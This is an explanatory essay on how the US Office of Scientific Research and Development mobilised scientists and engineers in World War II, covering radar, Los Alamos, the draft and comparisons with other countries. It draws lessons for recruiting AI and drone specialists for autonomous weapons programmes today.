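In June 1940, Vannevar Bush, an engineer who ran the Carnegie Institution, took President Roosevelt a one-page proposal for a committee led by civilian scientists to direct research on new weapons. Roosevelt approved it at once. A year later the committee became part of a larger agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which Bush also led.

Gross and Sampat (2022), in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, explain how the system worked. The committee decided at the start to pay universities and companies to do the research instead of doing it itself. This was a radical step, because the federal government then paid for very little outside research except in agriculture. A typical project went like this:

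1. Civilian scientists in one of the agency's divisions met officers who knew the problem, and wrote a short proposal with a plan, a cost and possible contractors.
2. The committee voted on proposals every week, and Bush made the final decision. He could approve an urgent request on the spot.
3. The division looked for a contractor that needed few new people and little new equipment.
4. The agency sent a letter of intent so that work could start. The signed contract usually followed weeks or months later.
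5. The researchers tackled the problem in whatever way they thought best and reported by an agreed date. Contracts often ran for about six months, and the agency extended them if the work was going well.
6. An Army or Navy liaison officer helped arrange field tests, and an OSRD office found a manufacturer for the first batch.
7. For some equipment, scientists went to the front to fix faults and teach the troops how to use it.

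To find contractors, the committee wrote to the heads of 725 colleges and asked 50 of the best-equipped for details of their laboratories. The list was ready by early August 1940, about six weeks after Roosevelt created the committee. Baxter's *Scientists Against Time* (1946), the OSRD's official history, reports that the chemists had approved work at 19 institutions by the end of that month. The committee placed more than 200 contracts in its first year. By comparison, the Pentagon took 15 months to pick seven companies for Replicator's software.

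The agency also paid its contractors' overheads, such as administration and building upkeep, so universities could take on large projects without having to find that money elsewhere.

Patents caused more trouble because the first contracts let the government alone decide who would own an invention, and several companies refused to sign. They were lending their best people at cost, and they feared that the government might license the results to a competitor and not to them. After long negotiations, the committee offered a different clause that gave the contractor the first right to patent an invention and let the government use it free of charge for military purposes. The original clause stayed in force for the big university laboratories, where the government had supplied much of the equipment and staff.

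Bush's scientists never found it easy to work with the armed forces. Liaison officers kept moving to other posts, and the Naval Research Laboratory saw the scientists as rivals. Military testers sometimes misused a new device and concluded that it did not work, so the OSRD began sending its own people into the field.

### Money, people and results

The budget grew from $6.2 million in the first year to $39.6 million in the second and $142.5 million in the third. By mid-1946 the OSRD had spent more than $536 million on over 2,500 contracts, according to Gross and Sampat, although a shorter article of theirs puts the number of contracts at over 2,200. The spending is worth about $9 billion in 2022 dollars, a little over half of what the Pentagon wanted for buying unmanned systems in 2027 alone.

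Baxter writes that "manpower, not money, constituted in the long run the limiting factor". By October 1941, two months before the United States entered the war, OSRD research already involved 78% of the country's leading physicists and 52% of its leading chemists. Later growth had to come mostly from students, less prominent scientists and people trained in other subjects.

The work led to nearly 8,000 inventions and over 10,000 technical reports. Those counts are a poor guide to military value, but some results were plainly important. By 1945 the forces had bought more than $3 billion worth of radar, over half of which OSRD contractors had helped develop. American firms made about 40 million units of penicillin a month in 1942, enough to treat roughly 40 patients, and nearly 650 billion in June 1945, enough for 650,000. The OSRD mainly persuaded companies to join the penicillin effort, passed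 information between them and organised the clinical tests, while the War Production Board helped them build the factories.

Other projects finished too late or failed. Researchers tested more than 14,000 compounds against malaria, including chloroquine, which became a standard treatment after the war. But atabrine protected the troops during the war. It had been on sale before the war and mainly needed safety tests and an order from General MacArthur. A parallel attempt to make synthetic penicillin failed during the war. It may have slowed production of natural penicillin, because companies hesitated to build plants that a synthetic drug could make worthless.

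Very few of these products had any autonomy. The proximity fuze, which the forces used by the million, was a tiny radio set inside a shell. It set off the explosive when it sensed an aircraft nearby, but gunners still chose the target and aimed the gun. Bush's 1968 foreword to Baxter's book also mentions target-seeking torpedoes. Aircraft dropped the American one near submarines, and it steered towards the sound of the propellers. It made its first attacks about 17 months after the project began. The torpedo would probably count as semi-autonomous today, because the aircrew had already picked out the submarine.

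### The MIT Radiation Laboratory

American researchers knew by 1940 that microwaves would make radar small enough for aircraft and much more accurate, but they had no device that could generate microwaves with enough power. That September a British mission brought over the cavity magnetron. In American tests it produced about 15 kilowatts, compared with about one watt from the best American device at the same wavelength.

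The committee chose MIT to host a new laboratory and approved the contract on 25 October. Its name, the Radiation Laboratory, was meant to make outsiders think it studied nuclear physics, which seemed too undeveloped to matter in the war.

Recruiters relied on personal contacts. Ernest Lawrence, who ran a particle accelerator laboratory at Berkeley, knew which physicists had used high-frequency equipment and persuaded many of them to join. About 600 scientists were due in Boston that month for a nuclear physics conference, where the organisers met likely recruits privately. The core staff had signed up by the end of the conference, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which later inherited some of the wartime laboratory's people and methods.

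Those recruits then brought in others. In ETHW's *Oral-History:Gerald F. Tape*, Tape remembers that Robert Bacher, a well-known Cornell physicist, visited around Christmas 1940 and decided to join. Tape left Cornell for the laboratory in February 1942. Louis Moose was a teaching assistant at Berkeley with a bachelor's degree when his professor recruited him in 1941, according to ETHW's *Oral-History:Louis F. Moose*.

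By 1945 the laboratory's staff came from 69 academic institutions. Most of the researchers were physicists, but others came from physiology, music and architecture. The laboratory trained women to replace young male technicians as they were drafted, and by the end of the war women made up 36% of all employees.

AIP, the American Institute of Physics, describes growth from 30 physicists to almost 3,900 people. Over the 56 months from December 1940 to August 1945, that means the laboratory doubled in size about every 8 months. But the final figure includes secretaries, mechanics and guards. Only 1,189 of the 3,897 employees were scientists or engineers, and their number doubled every 10 to 11 months. (MIT Lincoln Laboratory gives a lower peak of 3,500 employees.)

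| Date | What had happened | Months since the contract |
|---|---|---|
| 4 January 1941 | A test set on a roof detects buildings across the river | 2 |
| 10 March 1941 | First flight in an aircraft | 4.5 |
| 7 December 1941 | No microwave radar delivered to the forces yet | 13.5 |
| First half of 1942 | First sets reach the forces | roughly 15 to 20 |
| September and October 1943 | Aircraft with the radar destroy 25 submarines | about 35 |

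Baxter says that experts before the war expected a new weapon to take at least four years from the first idea to quantity production. The Radiation Laboratory was much faster, but it started after British physicists had already done the hardest part of the work. Germany accepted the four-year estimate and expected a short war, so it saw little point in starting work on new weapons.

The result in the last row of the table mattered most to the Allies. German submarines sank 117 Allied ships in November 1942 and only 9 in those two months of 1943. Radar was one cause of the decline, along with codebreaking, more escorts and longer-range aircraft. The physicists' work took almost three years to have its full effect on the submarine war.

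Much of that time went into manufacturing. The scientists had expected to hand over a working model for companies to copy, but the copies often performed badly until engineers redesigned them. Few companies had made anything similar, and those few were busy with other war orders. Manufacturers therefore sent engineers to the laboratory to learn about a radar set and draw up plans, and in the later years the same people often stayed with a project from design to production. The laboratory and its workshop also built about $25 million worth of urgently needed sets. That was less than 1% of the radar the forces bought, so the physicists could supply a few squadrons by hand but needed industry to equip a whole air force.

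### Los Alamos

The OSRD also ran the early research on the atomic bomb. Nobody knew which method of making the explosive material would work, so the OSRD paid for five at once and dropped two in 1943. The Army took over the contracts that May. Los Alamos, the Army's new laboratory in New Mexico, designed the bomb and tested one in July 1945.

Los Alamos had about as many scientific staff as the Radiation Laboratory but started more than two years later, when most good physicists already had war work. The government therefore had to staff its most urgent project partly by taking people from its second most urgent, radar. Kenneth Bainbridge had worked on radar in the United States and Britain before he took charge of the bomb's test site, according to Sopka (1977), in *Interview of Kenneth Bainbridge*. AIP's *Edwin McMillan* records that McMillan went from MIT to a Navy sound laboratory in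 San Diego and then to Los Alamos.

Recruits also had to live on a remote site under strict secrecy. Edward Condon came at the invitation of the director, Robert Oppenheimer, but left after a few weeks, as AIP's *Edward Condon* notes. In his resignation letter, he complained most about the security rules, which made it hard for scientists to talk to colleagues elsewhere.

### The National Roster and the draft

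In 1940 the US government began a National Roster of Scientific and Specialized Personnel, a punch-card index of people with technical skills. Swann Galleries' *Punch Card Index* reproduces a January 1941 letter from Roosevelt to the roster's director, the psychologist Leonard Carmichael, praising its "practical" approach. According to a wartime chart, digitised as *The National Roster* (2021), the roster was meant to give the federal government the facts it needed about staff and equipment in universities, industry and state government.

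The Roster eventually listed about 400,000 people, far more than the 137,000 research scientists that a presidential board estimated the country had after the war. It showed who had which skills and where they worked, information the Pentagon still lacked about its own AI specialists in 2025. But a place on the Roster did not keep anyone out of the Army. According to Stone's *Student Draft Deferment and US Higher Education*, neither scientists nor science students had a general exemption. An employer had to ask the local draft board to postpone a person's call-up, and the board decided each case, usually without any scientific knowledge.

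Engineering students were a particular worry, because drafting them in 1942 would mean fewer engineers in 1945. Time reported during the war that an official engineering committee wanted immediate, temporary deferments for students at recognised engineering schools.

The OSRD and its contractors requested deferments for 9,766 people and lost only 64, or 0.7%, to the draft, but Baxter warns that this figure leaves out most of the damage. The agency did not request deferments for many able young men because their chances looked hopeless, and it avoided hiring others. Hundreds of scientists it needed, and perhaps thousands, chose to join the forces instead.

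Winning the deferments also took up research leaders' time. In the spring of 1944 the draft director for Massachusetts demanded 50 men from the Radiation Laboratory. Karl Compton, MIT's president, told the War Department that the draft accounted for nine-tenths of his best colleagues' worries. Bush managed to keep the men at the laboratory, but only after months of argument.

Several drug companies were paying for malaria research themselves. Because their chemists were not working under a government contract, no agency could ask for their deferment, and Bush had to take up their case with the Army. Ukrainian makers of drone parts have much the same problem when they lack state contracts.

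The Army wanted these men because in the last winter of the war it could not replace all its casualties, and some divisions stayed at the front for months. In January 1945 the OSRD was allowed to keep all its staff aged 26 to 29, but industry was due to lose 70% of its scientists in that age group. Bush thought this dangerous, because industry still had to manufacture what his laboratories had designed.

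### The 1948 survey of scientists in uniform

After the war the Army tried to find out how well the forces had used the scientists they did take. *Scientists in Uniform, World War II* (Delo, 1948) reports the results of a survey for which scientific and engineering societies sent out 134,598 questionnaires. They got 69,350 back, including 15,157 from people who had served in uniform.

The survey sorted them into five groups by how far their service had used their training.

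| Use of their training | Share |
|---|---|
| In their own field and at their level, for most of their service | 29.6% |
| In their own field and at their level, for at least half of it | 15.4% |
| In a related field throughout | 18.3% |
| In their own or a related field, but only briefly | 13.7% |
| Not at all | 23.0% |

Forty-five percent of these scientists and engineers worked in their own field for at least half of their service, while almost 37% rarely or never used their training. The second group was about 5,600 people, nearly five times the number of scientists and engineers at the Radiation Laboratory. Most were chemists, biologists and engineers who could not simply have moved into radar, but the military still misused many trained people during a shortage. Delo thinks that up to 50,000 scientists served in all.

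How they joined made a large difference.

| Way into the forces | Share of the scientists | Hardly used their training or never did |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | 25.4% | 48.1% |
| Voluntary enlistment | 21.3% | 44.2% |
| Reserve | 23.8% | 35.7% |
| Commission straight from civilian life | 29.5% | 22.7% |

Direct commissions may have worked best because the forces gave them to people they already wanted for particular jobs. Those people were probably also older and better qualified, so the table does not prove that commissioning every drafted chemist would have halved the waste.

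Among civil and mechanical engineers, 74.9% of those in civilian war jobs were in the group whose skills were best used, compared with 33.9% of those in uniform. Keeping engineers out of uniform seems to have been the simplest way to use their skills, although an army also needs some technical people at the front.

The survey has weaknesses. Nearly half of the questionnaires never came back, and the response rate ranged from 31% for geographers to 80% for psychologists. People with a grievance may have been more likely to reply. Engineers and psychologists rated themselves, while in most other fields the analysts rated people from their lists of postings. But the main finding would hold even if the errors were large. Of more than 2,000 respondents who suggested how to allocate scientists in a future war, only about two wanted to keep the existing draft system. About 60% wanted a national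 pool that would assign people to jobs.

### Britain, Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union

Britain had started earlier, and before war broke out in 1939 its Ministry of Labour was working with the Royal Society and professional bodies on a Central Register of people with scientific and technical qualifications. A separate list of reserved occupations kept many of them out of the forces. The physicist and novelist C. P. Snow was among the officials who matched scientists to war jobs. Baxter concedes that the United States handled its scientists clumsily compared with Britain, though he had good reason to praise his own side.

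Germany is the clearest example of a state mobilising its scientists badly. It drafted thousands of them into the forces and kept drafting more after it was obvious that the war would be long. Hitler ordered a halt to basic radar research in 1940, and it did not resume until 1942. That year Werner Osenberg, an engineering professor, began to review which researchers the Navy could use. The forces released several thousand scientists in 1943, which Baxter thinks was too late to have much effect.

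Germany recalled conscripted scientists roughly three and a half years into the war. A scientist who returned to a laboratory in late 1943 had about 18 months before Germany surrendered, roughly the time the Radiation Laboratory took from receiving its contract to having its first radars in service. Besides conscription, German research also suffered because rival organisations competed for the same resources and most university scientists, whether or not they were in the Army, had no part in war research at first. German engineers still produced jet fighters and ballistic missiles, so the country had not run out of talent.

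Baxter estimated that Japan used its academic scientists only about a tenth as effectively as Britain or the United States did. The Japanese Army and Navy gave these scientists small grants and told them very little. The two services also built separate radar systems for identifying friendly aircraft, on different frequencies, so neither could recognise the other's planes, a problem that more physicists would not have solved.

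The Soviet Union imprisoned some of its engineers and made them work in guarded design offices. The secret police set up these offices after arresting much of the aircraft industry's leadership in the late 1930s. In one of them, Andrei Tupolev, the country's best-known aircraft designer, led a team that produced the Tu-2 bomber. The bomber first flew in January 1941 and reached the front in large numbers about three years later. Sergei Korolev, who later ran the Soviet space programme, spent months in a Siberian labour camp before the police moved him to Tupolev's office.

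Imprisoned engineers designed the Tu-2, a good aircraft, so prisoners can do difficult engineering work. But the police had also shot two leaders of the rocket institute where Korolev had worked, and the survivors lost months or years to interrogation and the camps. The prison design offices recovered part of the capacity that the arrests had destroyed. Their work is not evidence that force produces more engineering than leaving these people in their jobs would have.

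### Ukraine's exemptions today

Ukraine exempts people from conscription mainly through their employers. In 2025, a company the government listed as critical could normally exempt up to half of its draft-age staff, while an arms maker could exempt all of them. This is much quicker than having a local board decide each engineer's case, and it also covers the technicians and assemblers engineers depend on.

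The exemption system also has drawbacks. An engineer who leaves to start a drone company loses the exemption until the new firm qualifies, so the system favours established producers over newcomers. It gives people a reason to take factory jobs to avoid mobilisation, whether or not they are good at the work. Every exempt worker is also one fewer recruit for an army short of infantry. There seems to be no published count of Ukraine's exempt engineers, so it is hard to say how well the policy protects the skills that autonomous weapons need.

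### How far a government could copy the OSRD

Gross and Sampat think the OSRD is a useful model for a crisis, but they warn against copying it too literally. The OSRD started with almost no competition. In 1940 dozens of universities could do funded research. Now nearly 300 can, along with thousands of firms, and several large government agencies already fund research. Bush also had an almost unlimited budget, direct access to the president and few existing rules to follow. They add that much of the history comes from people who helped run the agency, some of whom had policies to promote.

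Many of their doubts concern climate change and pandemics, where millions of private buyers have to adopt whatever researchers invent. Weapons are closer to the wartime case, since the military is still the main customer. A government that started a crash programme in peacetime could copy the letters of intent and the six-month contracts within weeks, but the public mood would be harder to recreate. During the war, the forces drafted more than 10 million men, and nearly every scientist had friends or relatives among them. A peacetime government could not count on 78% of the country's leading researchers joining.

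James Conant, one of Bush's deputies, argued that basic research should be done before a crisis, and that in wartime researchers should apply what they already know. This is fairly encouraging for autonomous weapons, because target recognition already works to some extent and most of the remaining work is engineering and testing.

Mobilising researchers also has drawbacks that appear later. Gross and Sampat's *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19* (2021) treats the disruption of other research as one of the main trade-offs. Their *Crisis Innovation* (2022) describes wartime secrecy orders, which at the peak covered more than half of new patent applications in fields such as radar and synthetic materials, and in some cases 90%. The orders kept the technology secret but made it harder for other inventors to build on it.

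### Private firms and foreign specialists

The biggest difference today is that most AI specialists work for private firms, which also own much of the computing equipment and data they need. The OSRD relied on universities, partly because it expected industry to be busy making weapons. Ten universities received 61.5% of its spending, while the top ten companies received only 12.5%.

A government that signs a contract with an AI company or a drone maker has an easier task in one respect than the OSRD had, because it gets a team that already works together and the company goes on paying the salaries. The OSRD had to persuade 69 institutions to release people and then house them in hastily built wooden laboratories. Even the modest gap between academic and industrial pay caused trouble at the Radiation Laboratory, which had to introduce merit increases in 1942 to keep up morale. The gap is much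 wider now, so moving AI engineers into a government laboratory would be expensive as well as slow.

Companies can refuse a government's terms. In 1940 firms refused over patents, and the government changed the contract because it could not do without them. In its 2026 dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon did not have to give way, because competitors were ready to take over. A state with only one or two capable suppliers would probably have to negotiate, as Vannevar Bush did in 1940.

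The wartime programmes relied on foreigners more than their security rules might suggest. Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen when he led the team that achieved the first nuclear chain reaction in December 1942, and he had been classed as an enemy alien until shortly before. Officials in Britain barred Otto Frisch, an Austrian refugee, from radar work, which they considered the more important secret, so he turned to uranium and helped show in 1940 that a bomb was feasible. Many AI specialists in the United States today are also foreign citizens.

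The risk of espionage was also real. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, passed details of the bomb to the Soviet Union. So did Theodore Hall, who was born in New York. Citizenship was a poor guide to who would spy, and individual security checks missed both men.

Today a US security clearance normally requires citizenship, and export rules restrict what a weapons maker may show its foreign employees even when the work is unclassified. Suppose a company has 40 people working on target recognition, and half of them are foreign citizens without permanent residence. Under the ordinary rules, it may have only 20 people available for a weapons contract. A government that needed the work done quickly could license the other 20 individually, have them work on general image recognition that the rules do not cover, or speed up their applications for residence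 and citizenship. Any of these should take much less time than training 20 replacements, provided that officials start before the contract begins.
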